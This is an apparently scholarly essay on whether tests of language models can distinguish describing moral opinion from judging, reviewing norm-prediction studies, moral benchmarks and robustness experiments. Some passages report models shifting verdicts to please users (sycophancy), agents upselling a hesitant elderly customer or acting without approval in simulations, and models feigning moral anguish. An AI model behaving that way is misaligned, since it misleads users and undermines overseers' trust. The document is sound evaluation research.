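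One might also reply that calling an act right or wrong can itself be morally significant. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he may move his mother into a care home against her wishes, is told "Yes, that would be fine", and acts on it. If a friend had given him that answer without asking anything about his mother, we would blame the friend. Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who think a chatbot virtuous may follow its advice uncritically, though their participants said they were fairly unwilling to ask one for moral advice. A conversation with someone who needs advice can therefore reveal much more about a chatbot's conduct than an examiner's question about whether Mr X should have lied, since the answer to the examiner has no effect on Mr X.

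The distinction between attributing and performing also leaves out judgement. For Thomas and Hussain, someone who calls a lie wrong only because he knows his audience does is still attributing a predicate, though he has not judged the lie.

### What each test can detect

Describing, judging and acting can therefore come apart. The program in the gridworld may act fairly without describing fairness, and a man who eats meat and believes it is wrong has judged without acting accordingly. The tests differ in which of the three they can detect:

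| Test | Describing | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes, if the interrogator asks about enough unfamiliar cases | No, because predicting what people would say is enough | Only what the machine does by talking, such as giving bad advice |
| Descriptions of actions | No, because the machine need not use words | Weakly, because the same conduct could come from a judgement, a prediction or a trained habit | Yes, but only whether it acts as people do |
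| Comparison of actions | No, for the same reason | Weakly, for the same reason | Yes, by the interrogators' own standards |
| Comparison of written answers (Aharoni and colleagues) | Partly, since it shows that a system can produce reasons that readers find persuasive | No | No |
| Choice and reason (the story of Aimer) | Partly, since the form supplies the possible answers | No | No, because the robot only states what it would do |

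These tests all compare the machine with people, and none compares what the machine says with what it does. A machine might condemn lying throughout the conversation test, lie to its customers throughout the action test, and pass both, because many people do the same. An interrogator who saw both records would have some reason to doubt that the machine believed what it said about lying. She could not be sure, since people who sincerely condemn lying sometimes lie. But if the machine told customers the truth even when this lost it a sale, and nobody had trained or ordered it to do so, the two records together would be better evidence of a judgement than either alone.

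## Questions that call for a description and questions that call for a judgement

A program can get through a conversation about morality by predicting what people would say, as long as the interrogator's questions can be answered that way. Most tests of language models are simpler than a conversation. They are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with a rule for marking the answers, so anyone can read the questions and work out what answering them requires.

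### Seven questions about the nurse

An examiner could ask about the nurse who read her neighbour's file in at least seven ways:

| Type of question | Example | What a system that only describes could do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What does "breach of confidentiality" mean? | Answer fully |
| Classification | Was this a breach of confidentiality, a theft or neither? | Answer fully, by applying the definitions |
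| Attributed view | Do most Americans think she did wrong? | Answer fully, if it can predict opinion |
| Conclusion of a named theory | What would a utilitarian say about it? | Answer fully, with a detached statement |
| Verdict | Did she do wrong? | Predict the usual verdict and leave out "most people think" |
| Verdict with reasons | Did she do wrong, and why? | Add the reasons that people usually give |
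| Choice of action | You are on duty and can open your neighbour's file. Do you? | State what a respectable nurse would do or, if it controls a real computer, do it |

Only the requests for a verdict, for reasons and for a choice call for a judgement. But a system without any moral views could give acceptable answers to these too, so the examiner can't tell from the question alone whether the answer was a judgement.

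The wording of a question can also mislead the questioner about what she has asked. "Sort these acts into wrong and not wrong" looks like a request for classification but calls for a moral judgement on every act. "How appropriate is it to sing on a bus?" might be a question about the customs of bus passengers or about what the person answering thinks of it.

If a system bases its verdicts on predictions of what people think, its verdicts will be only as good as those predictions. So if language models were bad at predicting opinion, we could rule out such predictions as the explanation for their good verdicts.

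### Predicting what people find acceptable

Models are very good at predicting everyday social norms, at least for the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since retired, to estimate the average rating of each scenario.

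GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the averages than any of the 555 people's ratings. Three models from later in 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) did better than at least 96 per cent of the people, even when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers.

However, the models estimated an average, whereas the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a group rate singing at a football match 9 and the other half rate it 5. The average is 7, so a model that answers 7 is exactly right and everyone in the group is two points off. But nobody has made a mistake, and they may all know what the average is. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for singing on a bus, but less so for moral questions, where people often hold views they know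 are in the minority.

In a later preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people and six models all estimated the averages for the same 555 scenarios, which removes this difficulty. It reports that the models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though the researchers had asked them to estimate what the population thought. They seem to have given a judgement when asked for a description, whereas one might suspect a language model of describing when asked to judge.

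The models made similar mistakes, so averaging their estimates hardly helped, while averaging people's estimates helped a great deal. Strimling and colleagues had also found that models tend to err in the same direction. For instance, Americans rated reading in church 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and two of the other three models also estimated much too low. The researchers suggest that people thought of reading hymns and scripture, whereas the models treated reading as disruptive to a service.

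### Predicting what people elsewhere think

Models do much worse at describing how societies differ. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

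The models made societies look too similar. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was less than half the spread in the survey. They were also poor at picking out which societies were stricter about a given act. The four models' average correlations with the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would mean exactly the right pattern and random guessing would give about 0. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ over vulgar behaviour.

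Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in English or Arabic. The survey is an imperfect standard, since about 70 per cent of the respondents in a typical society were students. But telling GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings made little difference, so the student sample probably doesn't explain the result.

Models have a similar weakness in estimating moral values, and the pattern is more worrying. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, including the psychologist Mohammad Atari, compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (2026). The models described Western populations more accurately than others and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East.

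*Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, by the journalist Eric Dolan (2026), describes the questionnaire, which measured how much people care about six things: compassion, equality, fair reward, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. When the researchers repeated the test in the local languages of nine non-English-speaking countries, the models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

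The models in that study are older than those Eriksson's team tested, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually well educated or well connected. Still, both studies suggest that one should not treat a language model's answer about what Moroccans think as a poll result.

These are failures of description, and they don't count against the ability to judge. Atari points out that American liberals and conservatives also misjudge each other's values, yet both groups plainly make moral judgements. But the failures can mislead an examiner, because a system that reports the majority's opinion can only report its estimate of that opinion. If it wrongly estimates that most people disapprove of reading in church, it will say that reading in church is unacceptable. The examiner may then mistake the bad estimate for the system's own moral judgement.

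Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming any society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they had given for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The models' ratings were not especially close to real American ratings, which suggests that they resembled the models' own estimates of American opinion. So when a question names no population, a model may answer for an American one without mentioning it. But a person who grew up in Ohio might also give ratings close to her idea of American opinion, and those ratings could still be her own.

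### One respondent or a whole population?

Researchers sometimps put the same moral question to a model many times and treat the answers as a sample of the public. If 80 per cent of people think the nurse did wrong, they hope the model will give that answer about 80 times in 100. Models usually don't reproduce the split. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models of the time eight published experiments on moral and legal judgement, and found that the models' answers tended to vary less than people's.

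But a colleague who thinks the nurse did wrong will also give the same answer a hundred times, and nobody would say she describes public opinion badly, because nobody has asked her about it. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, recommend asking directly for the distribution of answers, for example what proportion of people would choose each one. In tests on 144 moral scenarios rated by Americans and 38 questions about family values from 32 countries, direct questions recovered the range of people's answers better than repeated sampling did.

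A model may therefore have information about how much people disagree and still give the same verdict every time. Someone who has a view and also knows what others think would do this, but so would a system that always outputs the most popular answer, so the steady verdict is not evidence for either explanation. The study does show, however, that asking for a verdict and asking for a distribution can draw quite different information from the same model.

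Dillion and colleagues also asked models for their own moral ratings and treated the distance from people's ratings as the model's error. That makes sense if the aim is to simulate people, but in a test of whether a model can judge, it would count every disagreement as a mistake. A philosopher who thought eating meat was gravely wrong would score badly on such a test for saying so.

### What the benchmarks ask

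*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. In all but one, researchers asked the models for verdicts, and in 33 they also asked for justifications. In 52 of the 69 (75 per cent), they marked the verdicts against a reference answer, which might come from paid annotators or experts.

The typical benchmark, like the test of Delphi against its annotators, uses questions that call for a judgement, but a system can get full marks by describing what people judge. Only 10 papers included a check of whether a verdict that differed from the reference answer was still reasonable.

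Snoswell and colleagues have a more basic objection to reference answers. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, and adding up their opinions may not produce a coherent view. Suppose a committee of three votes on the nurse's case:

- Ann thinks that the nurse had no professional reason to open the file, that opening a file without one is wrong, and so that she did wrong.
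- Ben agrees that she had no professional reason, but thinks that harmless curiosity is not wrong, so he clears her.
- Carla thinks that opening a file without a professional reason is wrong, but believes that a doctor had asked the nurse to check it, so she clears her too.

Two of the three members think she had no professional reason to open the file, and two think that opening a file without one is wrong. Yet two deny that she did wrong. Each member is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would score 100 per cent for describing the committee's opinions, but nobody could sensibly hold all three of those opinions as a moral view.

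The survey also found that nearly all the benchmarks present cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out. For example, "A nurse reads the file of a neighbour, who is not her patient, out of curiosity" omits irrelevant details, such as the colour of the file, and includes the fact that the neighbour is not her patient. In a real hospital, someone might have to notice the problem in a log of several thousand entries. Snoswell and colleagues say that experimenters who package cases in this way do 99 per cent of the work for the model. By their assessment, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information to search, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

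This objection is about skill. Someone who never notices a wrong until a colleague points it out may still judge it once he has heard the facts. But packaged cases also make description easier, because the facts the author chose to mention strongly hint at the answer she expects.

Thirteen papers tested whether an instruction, such as to reason as a utilitarian, can steer a model towards a different moral outlook. Snoswell and colleagues want more of this, since a moral adviser in a diverse society should be able to work within its users' values. A model that follows such instructions well has shown that it can make detached statements. This might even be easier for a system with no view of its own than for one with strong convictions.

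### The value problem and the norm problem

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), of the RIET Lab at the University of Connecticut, divide tests of machine morality differently. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, they distinguish the "moral value problem" from the "moral norm problem". The moral value problem is whether a model's outputs reflect what people generally care about. The moral norm problem is whether the model can pick out what matters in a situation, apply the principles of a moral theory to it, and reach a verdict with a valid justification. They complain that researchers often test for the first and present the results as evidence of the second.

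Their complaint is fair, because a model could match a survey of values without being able to work out what any principle implies. But the distinction between values and norms is different from the distinction between describing and judging. The Catholic expert on Rabbinical law picks out what matters in his friend's situation, applies the principles and justifies the result, though he accepts none of them. He could therefore pass a good test of the moral norm problem without making a moral judgement of his own.

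In the lab's own test, for example, researchers took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which centre on outcomes, duties and character respectively. They showed a model the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. One argument concerns a machine that would give anyone who plugged into it a lifetime of pleasure but cut them off from reality. Its premises are that refusing to plug in would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that refusing is not irrational. Its conclusion is that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself. A hedonist, who thinks it is, could complete the argument correctly and still reject one of the premises.

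A second model marked the answers by precision (*P*, the proportion of the listed claims that were right) and recall (*R*, the proportion of the right claims that the model listed), and combined them into a single score:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of a possible 1. These scores are low in large part because the scoring method penalises extra answers. If a model lists four possible conclusions and one is correct, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.4. Models often listed several conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give, its score for finding premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and other models improved by similar amounts.

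Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. They admit that the test does not show whether a model can apply a theory to a new case, and that they have no human scores for comparison. The marking model's scores also agreed only moderately with a human marker's.

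Researchers can mark a verdict and its justification separately. Scale Labs did this with a test called MoReBench, in which models met over 80 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of the criteria for logical reasoning. A single mark for the verdict would have hidden this difference. But a model with good marks for reasoning may not have reached its verdict through the reasons it gave.

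### From sentences to choices

An examiner has to establish what a language model's verdict is before marking it, and the model's answer may change when the examiner rewords the question. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) developed a careful method for dealing with this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their method is still useful, although the 28 models they tested are now obsolete.

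Each of their scenarios offers two actions. For the nurse, these might be "I leave the file closed" and "I open the file". The method has three steps.

A model might reply "A", "I would leave it closed" or "The first option". Scherrer and colleagues use rules to count all of these as the same choice. They ask the question several times and use the proportion of replies that favour an action to estimate how likely the model is to choose it.

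**Averaging over question forms.** They word the question in three ways and present the two actions in both orders, which makes six forms. If *p*₁ to *p*₆ are the proportions of replies that leave the file closed under each form, the overall figure is

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₆) / 6

**Measuring uncertainty.** They use entropy, a measure of how evenly the replies are divided:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

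The entropy is 0 if the model always makes the same choice, about 0.7 if it splits its choices 80 to 20, and 1 if it splits them equally.

A model's replies can divide evenly for different reasons. Suppose one model leaves the file closed in half of its replies, whatever the form of the question. Another always picks whichever action comes first, so its replies show nothing about medical files. Both have an overall *p* of 0.5 and an entropy of 1. But if we average the entropies calculated separately for each form, the first model still gets 1, while the second gets 0. The difference between the overall entropy and this average measures how much the replies depend on the form of the question. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

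Scherrer and colleagues used 687 scenarios in which annotators agreed that one action was clearly better and 680 in which neither was. Most models chose the better action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the difficult ones. But in one clear case, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to cheat at cards by dealing from the bottom of the pack. In the difficult cases, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 often had clear preferences and agreed closely with one another. For example, all four strongly preferred to refuse a dying mother's request for help to end her life. The researchers suspect that this pattern came from tuning the models to suit human raters.

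The paper's title refers to "moral beliefs", but the method measures stable choices. Stability is necessary for crediting a model with a view, since nobody would take seriously a view that changed with the order of the options. It isn't sufficient, because a system that always reports the majority's opinion would be just as stable. Such a system would also give firm answers to difficult questions. If 55 per cent of people would refuse the mother's request, the system would refuse it every time.

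### A hundred questions

A made-up example shows how little an overall score may tell us. Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a panel of ethicists has supplied the reference verdicts. The majority of the public agrees with the panel on 90 questions and disagrees on the other 10. Consider four systems:

| System | Marks on the 90 questions | Marks on the 10 questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
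| Reports the majority's opinion perfectly | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Judges for itself, and agrees with the panel nine times in ten | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Reports the majority's opinion, but gets it wrong one time in ten | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Reports the ethicists' opinion perfectly | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The perfect reporter of public opinion and the system that judges for itself both score 90 per cent, so the total does not distinguish them. The reporter gets all 90 agreed questions right and the judging system gets 81, but a reporter who sometimes mistakes public opinion could also get 81. The 10 disputed questions are more useful than even a thousand more agreed ones, because a reporter gets marks on them only by mistake.

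If the reference verdicts had come from the public, there would have been no disputed questions, and a reporter that made the right number of mistakes could have matched any system's score. Many of the benchmarks that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, including those that use the majority vote of annotators, are in roughly this position.

The bottom two rows show why departing from the majority does not prove judgement either. The system that misreports public opinion gets one disputed question right by accident. The system with the perfect score has learned the opinions of a different group, and has never judged anything. A model tuned by a company's raters, or trained on its written rules, might depart from public opinion for a similar reason. Conversely, someone who thinks carefully about all 100 questions might agree with the public every time.

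An examiner can improve on this by asking the system, for every case, both what most people would say and whether the act was wrong. She should compare its verdict with its own estimate of public opinion, not with the poll. GPT-4.5 was mistaken about what Americans think of reading in church, so if it condemned the act, its verdict would differ from public opinion but match its own estimate, and would be no sign of independence. If a system says "Most people would condemn this, but it wasn't wrong", it is at least not presenting its estimate of the majority's view as a verdict. The examiner could then ask about ethicists, the company's rules and any other source whose view the system might be repeating. She can never check every source, but each one she rules out leaves fewer ways to explain the verdict as a report.

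### Declining to answer

A model may also answer "As an AI, I have no opinions on moral questions." The companies that make these models tell them when to keep their views to themselves, which is a simpler explanation for this answer than an inability to judge. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Claude should by default not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. In the version published in January 2026, Claude may decline to share a view even while acknowledging that it has one. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should by default take an objective point of view and give a fair account of the main positions on disputed questions.

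Some jobs also require people to keep their opinions to themselves. A civil servant who declines to tell a journalist what she thinks of abortion may have a firm view. She declines because of the rules of her job, and a model may likewise decline only because it was trained to.

Unlike silence, the sentence "I have no opinions" is a claim about the system. The claim may be true, but a model can learn to produce that sentence as it learns any other, so it is weak evidence about what the model can do. Scherrer and colleagues found that some models refused to answer a few of the study's questions, but answered once they were instructed not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions.

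That result shows that the models were able to produce a verdict, so inability doesn't explain their refusals. It doesn't show that they were withholding a judgement, since an actress can also say "It was wrong" on request without judging that it was.

Refusals can be informative when they are selective. The nurse's case is not a hot-button issue, so neither company's rule gives a model much reason to avoid it. If a model condemns the nurse but declines to give a view on abortion, it has evidently distinguished a question on which most people agree from one that divides them. But that takes knowledge of what people think, which a system could have without any moral views.

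Examiners also have to decide how to mark a refusal. When a model gave no valid answer to any version of a question in a particular form, Scherrer and colleagues entered 0.5 for that form, as if the model were undecided. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a calculation, but someone who won't say what she thinks of the nurse isn't necessarily undecided about her. Marking the refusal as a wrong answer would be worse, because a company could then raise its model's score for moral competence just by telling it to refuse less often.

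## Whether a verdict rests on moral reasons

Telling a model to refuse less often, or training it on the answers, may raise its score on a test of moral verdicts without changing why it condemns anything. If it answers that the nurse who read her neighbour's file did wrong, its answer may depend on the facts of her case, such as the neighbour having no say in who read the file, or only on how often people have written that snooping is wrong. The answer would be worded the same either way, and asking the model for reasons doesn't settle the matter, because it could repeat reasons that people have written down.

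### Performance and competence

Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues discussed this difficulty in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguishing moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to sums would reproduce their mistakes, such as those that come from believing division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

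Haas and colleagues call the examiner's difficulty the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises it as the risk that a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. Tests written for people make the problem worse, because models have usually trained on the questions and on what experts wrote about them.

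Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that are new to every model and mislead a system that guesses what the examiner wants to hear. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a man both father and half-brother to the same child, as would happen if his own father donated the sperm. Someone thinking about the case might ask who consented and what the family will tell the child. A system that matches patterns might mistake the unusual family relationships for incest, although no one has had sex with a relative.

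They also recommend changing one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Similarly, a verdict on the nurse should change if the neighbour had asked her to check his file, but not if she read it in spring. If a model handles many such changes correctly, including in unfamiliar cases, its verdicts depend on the right facts, at least in the sense that changing those facts changes the verdicts.

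Competence in this sense is different from judgement. A man who condemns the nurse only because people in a poll condemned her has judged her, but not because of anything she did. Conversely, the Catholic expert on Rabbinical law responds to every fact that matters under the code without endorsing the result. So a test of competence cannot prove that a model judges, but it can rule out the simplest alternative, that the model has copied a familiar sentence.

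Some people use "moral competence" in a stronger sense, reserving it for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Freire and colleagues note that current language models are not competent in that sense. May doesn't think current systems are competent even in the weaker sense, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Finding what matters

Most moral tests pick out the important facts for the model. Kilov and colleagues therefore ran two experiments to find out how much this helps. In the first, they took twelve cases from published studies and collected answers from members of the public and from six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each answer had to list the morally relevant features of the case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Then 590 other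 people compared the answers in pairs.

From these comparisons the researchers calculated a figure β for each model on each task. The probability that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

which is one half when β is 0. On identifying the relevant features, four of the six models beat the human answers. The best was GPT-4o with a β of 0.33, which means that assessors would prefer its answer about 58 times in 100. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks.

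The second experiment used twelve new cases based on everyday stories. The researchers removed morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. In this form, the nurse's case might describe a whole shift, including a broken printer and a colleague's birthday, and mention only in passing whose file was on the screen. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a β of −0.35, meaning assessors would prefer its answer about 41 times in 100. All six models still did about as well as the public at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

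We would expect this if some of the models' earlier success came from hints in the way the cases were written. But Claude's score fell only modestly, from about 53% in the first experiment to 41% in the second. Unlike the old cases, the new ones were both unfamiliar to the models and cluttered, so either difference could explain the drop. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each case, so the models had to compete with people who had put some effort into their answers.

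Kilov and colleagues also collected answers from professional moral philosophers, and the assessors rated these no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better than the public at noticing what matters in everyday situations, or the assessors, who were not philosophers, may have been unable to recognise a better answer. In that second case, the scores mostly reflect what persuades the general reader, a weakness the experiments share with the moral Turing tests.

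### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to decide in advance what a good answer should contain. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria for 1,000 cases. In one case, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. In the nurse's case, an expert might give +3 to "Recognises that the neighbour expected only the people treating him to read the file."

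A second language model checked which criteria each answer met. The researchers focused on "thinking traces", the working that some models write before they answer. On average, the traces of fourteen models met 53 per cent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations. This was far below their score for avoiding harm and slightly above their score for logical reasoning, which includes explaining why one consideration outweighs another.

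The test rewards long answers, because a model that mentions more points will meet more criteria. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their working. Models with better traces did not reliably give better final answers. Across models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length, and neither was statistically significant. So a good trace is weak evidence that the final answer came from good reasoning.

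Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. It scored the models' analyses against experts' lists of everything a good analysis should mention, but no sensible analysis mentions everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking criteria, as the experts had. For a sample of 100 cases, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained 83.6 to 89 per cent of the experts' criteria, whereas the same models' analyses had scored about 70 per cent.

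They also found that many of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rules, for instance by requiring two things at once or one particular line of argument. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the faulty criteria, 44 per cent of the 11,450 they checked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

These results show that models can identify what people consider relevant, but they are weaker evidence of how well models reason. A list can contain every important point about the nurse without showing which one settles the matter. Some of the tiny models that Zhu and Lazar tested also did suspiciously well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, captured 81 per cent of the experts' points. After the rewriting, another very small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4. The new criteria may be fairer, but they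 seem so easy to meet that they can't distinguish good reasoning from adequate reasoning. And although the rewriting followed a published rule, models were in effect revising the test that other models then took.

The models' lists also had more than twice as many unique points as the experts' lists. But many of these were general advice about writing an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The experts contributed more of the unique points about general duties and about effects on careers, relationships and institutions.

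Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody can tell whether a score of 60 per cent is good or bad without a human comparison. The original paper includes one that gives them some support. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality answers, of about 500 words each, to thirty of the cases. Under the same scoring formula, these averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Longer answers might have scored more, but a model that scores 0.7 is evidently not failing by human standards. Zhu and Lazar concede, however, that their results do not settle whether models reach their verdicts for the right sort of reasons.

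### Changing the wording

If the facts of a case determine a verdict, the verdict should stay the same when the wording changes. Haas and colleagues mention research in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

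The user's side in a quarrel can also affect a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, explain that tuning models to suit human raters has led the models to produce what appeals to people rather than what is true, which researchers call sycophancy. Libert and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy shifts verdicts that should stay fixed, and that verdicts unaffected by small changes of wording can still flip when a different character tells the story.

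Suppose the nurse asks a model about what she did and reads that her curiosity was understandable, while the neighbour asks about the same events and reads that she betrayed his trust. It may be right to answer them in different tones, and both replies could be true. Her asking might show remorse, which is relevant to how much to blame her. But if one reply is that she did nothing wrong and the other is that she did wrong, at least one is mistaken.

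Libert and colleagues measured the effect of wording on actions. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in charge of simulated tasks that each ended in a single decision:

- An agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for approval.
- An agent in technical support can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost.
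- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about personal data directly or send a link to the privacy policy.

The researchers worded each task in five ways without changing any relevant facts. They also varied the stakes over five levels, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the resulting 25 versions 100 times.

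For eight of the nine models, at least one task had a level at which rewording changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points. The largest gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 99 points, so one wording produced the action almost every time and another almost never. The models' decisions therefore depended partly on wording, which shouldn't matter, but they also depended on the stakes, mostly in a sensible way. Claude Sonnet recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost very little and in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

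Libert and colleagues combine four measures into one score:

*C* = (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^(1/4)

*S* measures how stable the model's decisions are under rewording. *M* measures whether they move in one direction as the stakes rise. *D* is decisiveness, which is 0 if the model acts in half of the runs and 1 if it always or never acts. *P* measures whether the model takes the better option once everyone involved agrees on it. If any of these measures is 0, *C* is also 0. No model averaged more than 0.75 over the three tasks.

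Decisiveness (*D*) was often low in the financial task, which the researchers took to mean that the same prompt led to opposite decisions about half the time. But they calculated *D* from an average over the five wordings. A model that always acted under some wordings and never under others would also get a low *D*, even though its decision would be predictable for any given wording.

A high score does not require moral reasons either. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical leak, and the researchers explain that several models scored high there by consistently siding with the engineer, however high the stakes. A model could do this by following the rule "Do what the engineer asks unless a manager objects", without understanding why a leak near a school is worse than a contained one. Stability is evidence of moral reasons only if the model also changes its verdict when the facts justify a change.

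If a model's verdict reverses when the nurse's story is reworded, the model is not describing the majority's opinion accurately either, because the rewording does not change what most people think of her.

### Ranking wrongs

Someone who weighs moral considerations against each other should be able to rank wrongs. If she thinks disloyalty is worse than unfairness, and unfairness is worse than disobedience, she should think disloyalty is worse than disobedience. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models meet this requirement, called transitivity.

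Five models read pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, and judged which violation was worse. The stories came in six sets, from the most serious violations to the mildest. Each model judged each set twice, with the order of the stories in every pair reversed the second time, which produced 60 sets of answers. In 36 of these, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking, but in only 8 did the model give every favoured answer a probability of at least 90 per cent.

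Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than luck would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 attempts. But the rankings depended heavily on which story came first. Reversing the order changed the result in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked hurting people's feelings sixth out of seven, then first after the reversal, while violations of sanctity fell from second to last.

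Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models had neat and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For at least three of these four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Someone who saw only the averages would have thought the models had an order of values that their choices did not follow.

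The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and other researchers have found that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they reason first. The same models might therefore rank wrongs more consistently if they could reason before answering. Passing the test would not establish competence, because a model that always chose the longer story would also produce a consistent ranking.

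### Calling a dilemma hard and always solving it the same way

Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu, of Harvard's Allen Lab, draw almost the opposite lesson from their "Crocodile Tears" study. According to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, they gave Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models "tragic" trade-offs, in which both options sacrifice something morally important and neither is clearly right. The models described these choices as difficult, yet all four picked the same option in nearly 87 per cent of the trials, usually workers' safety over something like environmental protection or vocational training. In earlier research, people chose between such options roughly at random. The researchers conclude that the models feign an anguish that doesn't affect their choices.

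They may be right about the anguish, because people usually call such choices hard and a model could learn to do the same. But someone can sincerely find a decision difficult and still make it the same way every time, as a judge may struggle over what sentence to pass and yet pass the same one in every similar case. Choosing at random doesn't show more respect for the reasons on each side. The human figures may also describe the group better than its members, since half of the participants could firmly favour safety and the other half the environment.

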